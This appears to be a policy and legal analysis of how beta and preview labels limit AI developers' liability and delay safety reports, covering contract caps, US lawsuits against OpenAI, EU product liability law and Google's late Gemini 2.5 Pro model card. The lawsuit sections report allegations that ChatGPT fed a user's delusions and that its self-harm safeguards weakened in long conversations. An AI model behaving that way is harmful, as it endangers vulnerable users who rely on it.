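| OpenAI, ordinary, with gross negligence | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| OpenAI, beta | $0 | 0% |
| OpenAI, beta, with gross negligence | Probably $0, but open to dispute | 0% or 100% |
| Anthropic, ordinary | $200,000, if it can find a ground | 20% |
| Anthropic, beta | $1,000 | 0.1% |

### How much the preview label takes away

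The ordinary terms would have helped the wholesaler much less if the fault had not been in a documented setting, and the model had instead misread last year's sales figures and ordered too much fish. OpenAI does not warrant that outputs are accurate, refuses liability for them, and makes the customer responsible for checking them. Anthropic also disclaims accuracy and leaves the checking to the customer, and xAI refuses liability for any damage from its models' outputs. Customers therefore have very little protection against plausible wrong answers, the most familiar fault of AI models, even before a beta clause applies, so the clause removes very little.

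xAI's ordinary warranty is also weaker than it first appears. The company promises that its services will substantially match their documentation, but if they don't, it only has to try to fix the problem. If it decides that a fix is impracticable, it lets the customer leave with a refund of prepaid fees for services it has not yet received. The wholesaler would still own the fish.

The preview label matters more when the loss is small compared with the customer's fees. If the wholesaler had lost $50,000, OpenAI's ordinary terms could have covered all of it, while the beta terms would have covered none. If it had lost $100 million, the ordinary terms would have covered at most $200,000, or 0.2%, so the beta terms would have made little difference. On this evidence, a preview clause does little to change a developer's incentive to prevent a single enormous loss to one customer, because the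 ordinary contract already leaves nearly all of that loss with the customer.

But the caps apply to each customer separately, and one fault can affect all of them. If the same setting failed for a thousand wholesalers like this one, OpenAI could owe up to $200 million under its ordinary terms and nothing under its beta terms. Anthropic would owe at most $1 million under its beta terms. The beta label can therefore greatly reduce the developer's share of the loss from widespread faults in documented functions, which also reduces how much testing is worth paying for.

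The protection a customer loses under the beta label can be worth even more when a third party sues. If a publisher sued the wholesaler for $1 million because the model copied its text into a brochure, OpenAI would generally have to cover the whole claim under its ordinary terms, because its liability cap doesn't apply to its indemnity for copyright and similar rights. Anthropic's ordinary indemnity for paid use is also outside its cap. Neither company has to provide any indemnity for a beta service. The indemnity gives a developer reason to check what it trained on and whether its model copies protected text, but no reason to look for the failure that led to the fish purchase.

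Ordinary software companies limit their liability in much the same way. ConductAtlas puts OpenAI's beta clause in a category of terms that it has found at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. The category is broad and includes terms from a credit-score service and a video medical consultation provider, so the figure doesn't show how many companies have a clause specifically for betas. It does suggest that online companies normally refuse to pay for most losses, and that such a refusal is not a sign that an AI developer is hiding an unusually poor product.

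Even a very large customer may not be able to change the beta clause. In April 2026, the US government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement for federal buyers. It drops the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and lifts the liability cap for fraud and for death or injury caused by negligence, but its beta clause is word for word the same as in the ordinary agreement of May 2025.

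### Changes in the wording

The warranty and liability sections of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the Services Agreement replaced, had no separate clause for beta services. The Business Terms incorporated OpenAI's service terms, which may have had their own rules for previews. By May 2025, the main contract itself disclaimed all liability for previews.

Anthropic, by contrast, softened its warning about beta services. Its *Service Specific Terms* (2025), effective from 1 May that year, called them "not suitable for production use", while the November 2026 copy says they "may not be suitable". The $1,000 cap did not change.

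Under the older wording, a customer who put a beta into a live system was ignoring a plain warning. The newer wording leaves the customer to judge whether the service is good enough, usually without knowing what tests Anthropic has run. One innocent explanation for the change is that customers were already using some beta features in live systems without trouble, which made the old sentence false. Whatever the reason, the change also makes it easier for Anthropic to sell beta services for serious use without taking on more liability.

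### Flagship models under a preview label

These terms matter more because Google applies the preview label to flagship models as well as minor features. A 2026 version of Google Cloud's preview terms exempts listed models from the bans on production use and on disclosing output when customers use them through its platform for building AI applications. The list includes Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two successive flagship models, along with smaller models and others for images, music and weather. Google's September 2025 terms had no such list.

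The exempt models are officially still previews, so the Pre-GA Offerings Terms apply to them. A company can therefore run its business on one of Google's leading models under terms meant for unfinished products. Demand probably explains some of this, since customers want the newest model immediately. But Google has kept the preview label while removing the restrictions that prevented preview users from exposing other people to a fault.

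The terms for OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra are less clear. The company's beta terms expressly cover services labelled "alpha", so unless the "alpha testers" of the model's advanced cyber functions signed something else, they had no contractual claim if OpenAI's most dangerous product harmed them. Customers of the ordinary version would have had the ordinary terms, unless OpenAI also called that version a preview.

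Anthropic's beta clause covers any service offered as a preview, which would include a flagship model. But Anthropic also runs programmes that give selected customers access to certain models or abilities, and these may require customers to accept extra terms before joining. The most important terms for a powerful unreleased model may therefore be unpublished.

### An honest warning, or a way to sell early

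The most charitable reading of these clauses is that they warn customers honestly. A business that dislikes the terms can wait for the finished product. OpenAI states that a beta may be less reliable and may change without notice, which should persuade a sensible wholesaler to test one on old orders before letting it spend money. Google's original restrictions fit this reading best because they forbade commercial use, and a company trying to pass off a half-tested model as finished would have no reason to do that.

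A less charitable view is that the clauses let a developer sell a model before testing it properly. The developer brings them into force by choosing to label a model a beta or preview. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI set no deadline for removing the label, although Anthropic describes its betas as temporary. They also don't have to meet any testing standard before charging for a preview. OpenAI may change a beta without notice, so a customer's test results may not apply to the version they use a few days later. Customers who rely on the ordinary service can end the contract if an update makes it materially worse, but that right does not cover changes to betas.

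The terms allow what the less kind view describes, but they aren't evidence that any developer has done it. Google's new exemptions and Anthropic's softer warning both make paid use of previews easier, which counts somewhat against the idea that the clauses are simply warnings about unfinished products. Yet a preview may have had as much safety testing as a finished model and lack only customer support or a guarantee that it will stay online. A customer would need the developer's test results to know, and none of the clauses in the table requires the developer to provide them.

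## What a disclaimer cannot exclude: American lawsuits and the EU's product liability law

A contract binds only the parties who agree to it, so a customer that accepts a preview clause gives up some of its own claims against the developer but not those of a third party whom the model harms.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who had been confiding in ChatGPT, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI in a Californian state court, and his own estate sued in a federal court. Both estates blame the chatbot for feeding his delusions. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because of the state case. The judge refused in April 2026, because whether ChatGPT contributed to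 a killing is not necessarily the same question as whether it contributed to a suicide. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI is responsible for either death. The terms of use that Soelberg accepted are a possible defence only against his own estate, because his mother's claim doesn't rest on any contract.

### "As is" in American law

Customers who did accept a disclaimer may still have some protection. Every American state except Louisiana has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law. Under these rules, a merchant who sells goods normally gives an implied warranty that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. Section 2-316 lets the seller exclude implied warranties with words such as "as is". The exclusion doesn't cancel an express promise, so if the documentation says that a setting will require approval before any money is spent, that promise usually still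 binds the seller.

Under the same section, a buyer who examines the goods as fully as it wishes before the contract has no implied warranty against defects that the examination should have revealed. A developer could therefore argue that a customer who tried a preview has no implied warranty against faults in the finished model that the trial should have exposed. Early access could then leave the customer to bear the loss from those faults, even without a disclaimer.

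It is uncertain whether any of this applies to online AI. The code's sales rules cover goods, meaning movable things, and courts have often treated software sold on a disc as goods. A customer who uses a model through an API receives nothing movable, which looks more like buying a service, though some courts may still apply the code by analogy. The uncertainty probably matters less to customers than it seems, because a service usually carries no implied warranty of fitness, only a duty to take reasonable care.

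Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, roughly one that is grossly one-sided and that the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate. Under the code, a limit on damages for physical injury from consumer goods is presumed to be unconscionable, but a limit on commercial losses is not. This rule would give little help to the food wholesaler from the previous section, whose loss from being left with $1 million of frozen fish was commercial.

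The wholesaler might do better with a claim of gross negligence. In 1992, New York's highest court held that a fire-alarm company could not use its contract to escape liability for gross negligence or limit it to a nominal sum. A $1,000 cap on a million-dollar loss might well count as nominal. California's Supreme Court refused in 2007 to enforce a release covering future gross negligence, although that case concerned a child's death at a summer camp, not a company's financial loss. If OpenAI had been grossly negligent, the wholesaler would have a fair chance of defeating the beta clause.

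Disclaimers are even weaker against claims for physical injury. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability law, published in 1998, states that disclaimers do not bar or reduce a valid claim for harm to persons from a new product. This rule applies only if the model counts as a product, which OpenAI disputes.

A company's terms also do not bind a state that enforces its own consumer law. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety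 testing. Iowa adds a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents, so a developer may be sued over the way it tests as well as for testing too little.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known case about the amount of testing concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025) makes seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and negligence, which does. The other three are unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action, which lets the parents pursue claims Adam would have had himself.

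The Raines allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May, and moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May. They say OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They also quote OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, as admitting that the process was "squeezed". OpenAI told the Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut corners. The complaint attributes the one-week figure to "reports" and names no internal document. The figure's repetition in other lawsuits since then, including Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), is not further evidence for it.

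OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before he used it. The company also pointed to its terms of use, which require teenagers to have a parent's or guardian's consent and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). It invoked its limited liability clause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit*. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that it also cited users' promise not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

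The liability clause looks like the weaker of these arguments, because California law lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, his heirs or representative can cancel them. The misuse argument does not need a binding contract. OpenAI can use the same terms as evidence that it forbade what Adam did, and ask a jury to blame him for some or all of the harm. His parents answer that he used the product in a reasonably foreseeable way, and a company with millions of teenage users will find it hard to claim that it never expected one to ignore an age rule.

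Neither side has won on these points. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined the case with eleven others, including the suit on behalf of Suzanne Adams, and halted all of them until a judge was assigned to the group. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and the executor of Adams's estate opposed it. At about that time, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether the product was defective, or whether it caused his death. In October, Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, filed four more suits, which it expected to be added to the group.

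An early dispute will be whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI's filings call it a "software based service". If the court agrees that it is a service, the strict liability claims could fail, leaving the parents to prove negligence. The nearest precedent is a Florida case against Character.AI, another chatbot company. The National Law Review article describes the ruling as holding that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq says the question remained open. Both readings have some basis, because the judge treated the app as a product as far as the claims concerned its design, but was only deciding whether the case could continue. The parties settled before she reached the merits.

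Developers are also likely to argue that a model's output is protected speech, or that it is covered by Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post. In June 2026, a California judge rejected similar arguments from Meta and YouTube after a jury had found them liable for harming a young user, though Meta expects to win on appeal. As Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains, the judge separated harm caused by a platform's design from harm caused by its content. That distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its design produces the content.

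### How tests become evidence

Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable company would take. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which a defendant is careless if B < PL, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Courts rarely calculate it literally, but the formula counts harm to everyone, whereas a developer making its own calculation counts only the losses it bears. In the earlier example, a developer that bore 30% of the loss stopped soon after its second week of testing. A third week would have cost $5 million and prevented about $14.5 million of harm to everyone, so under Hand's rule the developer was careless to skip it.

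Plaintiffs will rarely have such figures, so they look instead for a standard that the developer set for itself. If a company planned months of testing and did one week, its own schedule is evidence that a week was too short. This is why the disputed launch date matters so much in *Raine*. A company that planned only a week from the start would leave no such evidence, which unfortunately rewards planning less testing.

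The plaintiff must also show that more testing would have made a difference, and the type of test may matter more than its length. The Raines rely on OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. By their account, GPT-4o scored 100% on withholding instructions for self-harm when tested with single prompts, but 73.5% in longer conversations. If OpenAI used only single prompts before launch, ten more weeks of the same testing might still have missed the fault. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Still, an allegation that OpenAI used the wrong test is easier to connect to Adam's months of conversations than an allegation that it stopped testing too soon.

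The same system card illustrates the opposite risk, that publishing test results helps plaintiffs. On the day the Raines filed their suit, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines' lawyers cited this useful warning in the amended complaint as an admission. An internal report written before release would be more damaging, because it could prove that the company knew about a fault and launched anyway. In California, plaintiffs cannot use evidence of later repairs to prove negligence, but courts there have allowed it in strict liability cases.

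A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to write less down, or to test less. Testing less would be dangerous. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists grounds on which American courts have awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant as well as compensate the victim. They include selling a product despite a known danger without warning users, and failing to do adequate safety studies despite knowing of an increased risk. A developer that suspects a problem could therefore face punitive damages whether it ignores a test result or refuses to test at all. The safest course is to test, fix any problems found and record both the tests and the fixes. Developers still have a reason to keep their reports vague, but vague reports are less useful to the engineers who have to repair the next model.

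### The EU's product liability law

In the EU, an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products and counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notice highlights Recital 13, which treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The recital also covers software that customers use online, so the American argument over whether software is a product or a service largely does not arise. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

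The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write them into its own law. The original wording, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) repeats, was "after 9 December". The old directive covers only products placed on the market before that date, so neither set of rules would have covered products launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

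Only natural persons can claim under the directive, whether or not they bought the product. They can recover losses from death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, from damage to property not used exclusively for work, and from the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. The wholesaler with the fish and the bank with the double payments therefore get nothing from the directive and must rely on their contracts. A volunteer tester injured by a preview can claim, and neither an "as is" clause nor a $1,000 cap affects that claim, because Article 15 bars contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

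A "beta" label can still affect whether a court finds a product defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the manufacturer presented it, including its labelling. A clear warning against medical use might lower the level of safety users are entitled to expect from a preview. But according to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If the injured person was partly at fault, for example by ignoring the warning, a court may reduce the compensation.

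The manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a developer that missed a fault because it tested for only a week cannot use the defence if a known method would have revealed the fault. Knowledge that emerges later also counts for as long as the product stays within the manufacturer's control, which for a hosted model means until the developer retires it. If an outside evaluator publishes a new method of attack in March, a developer that hasn't applied it by the summer will struggle to argue that a fault it would have revealed was undiscoverable. Member states may abolish the defence for particular categories of product.

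Updates extend liability in a similar way. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the cause was an update under its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that changes a preview without notice, as OpenAI's terms allow, is therefore responsible for any defect the change causes. Releasing a better version of a model does not by itself make the old one defective.

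Claimants also get help with proof. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the developer may try to rebut this. The presumption applies if a company withholds a test report, but not if it never wrote one, a weakness that European law shares with American law. But in Europe the length of testing does not itself create or excuse liability, so the developer gains from testing mainly by preventing injuries.

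Courts have not yet decided whether the EU's new product liability directive covers harm caused by a chatbot's advice. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed dangerous health advice, and the new directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information too. The injured user would reply that the defect lies in the software that generated it. Until a court decides, claims that a model damaged a machine or a file are more likely to succeed than claims that its advice caused harm.

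### Whether a preview is on the market

The directive also leaves developers little room to argue that a preview has not reached the market yet. "Making available on the market" means any supply for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free preview therefore counts. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so an invitation-only preview that companies use in their work almost certainly counts too. Even if it didn't, the first use of a product in a commercial setting can count as "putting into service", which has the same consequences. The manufacturer bears the burden of proving that neither happened.

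The argument is stronger for a closed test by a hired evaluator. The European Commission's guide to its product rules says that handing over a pre-production unit for testing does not place it on the market while it is still being manufactured. Giving an evaluator a checkpoint to attack in a laboratory fits that description fairly well, but giving a bank a preview that it uses to answer its customers does not.

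Two other EU laws make some allowance for unfinished technology. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that connect to a device or network. Its Article 4(3) lets developers release unfinished software that does not meet those requirements, but only for as long as testing requires, and with a visible notice that the software does not comply and is not available for any purpose other than testing. A preview label, taken literally, would mean much the same. A preview that the developer also sells for live business use, as Google allows for some Gemini models, would not qualify. The exception covers "making available on the market", so a test version can be on the market even while the exception applies.

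The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It also treats free supply as making a model available. If a preview counts as making a model available, the duties for general-purpose models begin with the preview rather than general availability. For the most capable models, these duties include evaluating the model and reducing serious risks, so a developer has reason to do that work before inviting its first customers. The developer can avoid the earlier start by keeping the preview out of the EU.

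| | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Compensation for injured people | Security in design and maintenance | Documentation and, for the most capable models, evaluation |
| Applies from | Products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 | 11 December 2027 for most duties | 2 August 2025 for new general-purpose models; other dates for other rules |
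| AI services covered | Commercial software, including online services | Apps and devices with the online functions they need; most services used only through a browser fall outside | AI systems and general-purpose models |
| Treatment of test versions | No exception once supplied commercially | Allowed for a limited time, with a visible notice | Exempt before market placement, except in real-world testing |

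Neither allowance changes who pays for an injury. A developer could label its beta exactly as the Cyber Resilience Act requires and still owe full compensation under the Product Liability Directive.

For a few months, the start date also gives developers a reason to release previews early that is unrelated to learning from users. A product is "placed on the market" when it first becomes available, so a developer that launched a preview in November 2026 could argue that the general release the following January is the same product and falls under the old directive, which did not mention software. The argument gets weaker the more the model changed between the two releases.

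### One accident in two places

Suppose a company sells treadmills that use a preview model, reached through an API, to turn spoken instructions into speed settings. A runner asks for six kilometres an hour, the model sets sixteen, and the runner falls and breaks a wrist. Treatment and lost wages come to €40,000 if this happens in Germany, or $40,000 if it happens in California. The runner has never heard of the model's developer. The treadmill company has accepted preview terms that exclude all liability and has promised to indemnify the developer against claims from users.

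The preview terms do not affect the runner's claim in Germany, assuming that German law follows the directive. The runner can claim the whole €40,000 from the treadmill company, from the developer as the maker of a defective component, or from both. The court presumes a defect because a treadmill that jumps to sixteen when the runner asks for six has obviously malfunctioned. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the treadmill's design, perhaps because the company gave it no limit on acceleration. The runner can also claim for a phone broken in the fall if they used it privately, but not for a laptop used only for work.

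In California, the treadmill is plainly a product, so the runner has a straightforward strict liability claim against its maker. To recover from the developer, the runner must either persuade the court that a model behind an API is also a product or prove negligence. A negligence case would center on the developer's test records, including whether anyone tested the model on numbers that sound alike and recorded the results. As in Germany, the preview terms do not bind the runner. An American jury could also award punitive damages, which the directive does not provide for.

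Once the runner has been paid, the preview contract can affect which company bears the loss, because Article 15 protects only the injured person. If the developer paid the €40,000, it can demand the money from the treadmill company under the indemnity. If the treadmill company paid, it may have waived its claim against the developer. The directive expressly upholds such a waiver when the software maker is a small company, and otherwise leaves recourse between companies to national law. German courts are stricter than most about standard terms, even between businesses. If German law governed the contract, they would probably not let the developer exclude liability for gross negligence.

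So a developer whose contract is enforceable can owe full compensation and still bear none of the loss, as long as its customer can pay. But if a fault injures a thousand runners, their claims come to €40 million, and a treadmill company with €5 million would leave the developer with the other €35 million, or 87.5% of the loss. Mandatory liability therefore most encourages testing for faults that could injure many people through small customers' products, and least encourages testing for faults that would cause occasional injuries through large customers' products.

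### American laws and bills on liability waivers

Few American laws address this transfer of liability between companies. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have voided contract terms that made users take on liability for violations of the act in exchange for access to a model. A 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar clause. Both clauses would have covered only liability under the acts themselves, not ordinary personal injury claims.

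California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The states' attorneys general enforce these laws through civil penalties. An injured customer cannot sue for a breach, so neither law changes who pays for the runner's wrist injury. Another California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it does not change the terms of the preview contract.

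The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. As introduced, it would also mean that developers could not enforce terms in their contracts with deployers (the businesses that put an AI system to use) that waive rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability. The treadmill company could then try to recover from the developer despite the preview terms. Much would depend on what counts as unreasonable, because a developer would argue that a low cap is reasonable for a cheap, clearly labelled test version. That argument would be stronger for a trial on an empty treadmill than for a preview the developer sold for use with paying customers.

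## The "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A model's label can also affect when its developer publishes safety test results. The large AI companies have promised to report on the models they release, and a company that calls a model experimental can argue that the real release hasn't happened yet. Google made this argument in spring 2025 about Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time.

### From release to report

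Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. The company's announcement, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called it "our most intelligent AI model" and gave its scores in mathematics, science and coding, but no safety results. Developers and paying subscribers could use it immediately. Four days later, Google opened it to all users of the Gemini app, saying in a post quoted by Android Authority (2025) that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

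On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card, its name for a system card, because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card at the production launch. She described experimental releases as a limited way to offer a model, collect feedback and improve it, but by then this model was already widely available.

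Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It reported results from automated safety tests, in which the model broke Google's content rules slightly less often than an older Gemini model. It included no results on whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and it did not mention outside testers. Google added a section on dangerous capabilities on 28 April and published a longer technical report on the Gemini 2.5 series in June.

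The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, reported that the model had reached none of Google's "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level, and the model had reached the one for helping with cyberattacks. In one set of hacking challenges, it solved 75 of the 76 easy ones, 10 of the 13 medium ones and 1 of the 13 hard ones. Google said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. According to the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model's best attempts at two machine-learning research tasks beat the best reference solutions by human experts, although its average was below the human baseline. These results don't mean that Google should have withheld the model, but a company deciding in early April whether to give the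 model access to its network would have wanted to see the hacking results.

### What Google had promised

Google had made relevant promises at two international or government meetings. In July 2023, it and several other companies agreed to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promising to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The companies could leave out details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

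The promise covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered. Google had announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it on one well-known coding test, by 70.3% to 63.8%, but the promise concerns overall power.

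In May 2024, Google and fifteen other companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the archive AGORA reproduces in full. Three of its paragraphs matter here:

| Paragraph | What the companies promised | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks "before deploying that model or system" | They consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| VII | To "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the commitments | They may withhold what would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information whose disclosure would do more harm than good |
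| VIII | To explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" help to assess risks | None |

Neither document sets a deadline for publishing, and the Seoul text does not define "deploying". Google would find it harder to argue that the White House wording does not apply, because opening a model to hundreds of millions of people is a public release on any ordinary reading. Google could still say that the model card it published in April fulfilled the promise, though late.

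The Seoul text also did not require Google to give its model to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. It mentions only the companies' home governments (for Google, the United States), and companies had to consider those governments' evaluations only "as appropriate". Google did have to explain whether governments were involved. When Fortune asked in April whether the British or American institute had tested the model, Google did not address the question in its reply.

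### The parliamentarians' letter and Google's reply

On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it, and three more signed later. They argued that a developer has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it, even if the model is labelled "experimental". One signatory, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to send feedback when the brakes fail. The signatories asked Google to adopt this definition of deployment, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and state for each release which governments and outside organisations tested the model and when.

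Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also told TIME that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release. Neither TIME nor *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google saying when it considers a model deployed.

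The parliamentarians have the better argument about what "deployment" means. A promise to assess risks before deployment can't protect people from an unassessed model if hundreds of millions of them are already using it. That doesn't settle whether Google broke the promise, because Google says it did assess the risks. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document to the letter, accuses Google of breaking only the spirit of paragraph I but explicitly breaking paragraph VIII. The second charge is stronger because Google took five months to answer a question that needed only one sentence, though it could point to the lack of a deadline.

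### What the evidence supports

Critics complained that Google had not published its tests of the model, for which the evidence is strong, and that outsiders could not check them, for which it is fairly strong. They also suspected that Google had not tested the model, but the evidence for this is weak.

Google had benchmark scores ready on the day it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it published no safety results for 22 days and no results on dangerous capabilities for 34 days.

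During those weeks, the public couldn't check Google's conclusions, because it had neither the results nor the testers' names. Google eventually named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers, but TIME gives no dates for their work, so some may have had the model before release. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, the May card gives only Google's internal results. Google ran no open-ended chemistry tests of its own, saying that its outside testers covered the subject, so the card has no open-ended chemistry results. Any researcher could test the model once it was public, but only through the ordinary interface and without knowing what Google had already tried.

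Little evidence supports the claim that Google did no testing. In early April, a spokesperson told Fortune that before the release, the company had completed development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the model's team carry out. Google is the only source for this, but no evidence contradicts it.

It is less clear whether Google had finished testing this model for dangerous capabilities before release. The spokesperson did not mention those tests. The April card listed them among evaluations that took place "prior to release", but the May version moved them to their own section and dropped that phrase. Google explained there that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. If one model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the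 critical level. It could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on an older model's results and tested the new one afterwards.

In April, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, suggested that either Google had not finished its tests or it had a new policy of withholding the results until full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The May wording makes unfinished tests somewhat more likely. But by then the card covered two versions of the model, which may be why Google rewrote the sentence.

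### How a label postpones a duty

If a developer promises to publish on "release" or "deployment" and nobody has defined the word, the developer decides when the duty begins. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "Experimental" in March and published its model card in April under the label "Preview". The model itself had not changed, according to a footnote in Google's May card.

A model that keeps its "experimental" label may never become subject to the duty to publish a model card. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a note, Google released it "as an experimental model only". Labels can also exempt a model from a promise. In April 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", Kahn and Nolan reported. GPT-4.1 trailed OpenAI's reasoning models on many benchmarks but was more capable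 than GPT-4o, which had received a safety evaluation.

Publishing the report later can also affect testing. A developer that must publish at launch has to finish its tests by then or admit that it hasn't. If it can publish a month later, it can finish them while the public uses the model. The developer may also bear a smaller share of any loss while the model is newest, because there is no published report to cite against it.

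In March, Google could have published a short card that listed the finished and unfinished tests. Its point about feedback was reasonable, since an experimental model may change so quickly that a full report on each version would soon be out of date. But when Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May, it added that version to the existing card, repeated some of the cyber tests and relied on the March version's results for most other dangers.

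### Choosing a better trigger

A promise could instead depend on the number of users, public access, payment or general availability. The table shows how each criterion applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a hypothetical preview for twenty firms, each with 500 staff who use and pay for the model.

| The duty to publish begins with | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preview for twenty firms | How a developer could delay it |
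|---|---|---|---|
| One million users | Probably within days of 29 March | Never, unless the firms' customers count | Cap the invitations |
| Public access | 25 March, or 29 March if access must be free | Never | Require an application |
| Payment | 25 March, through subscriptions | First day | Give the preview away |
| General availability | June | When the preview label comes off | Keep the label |

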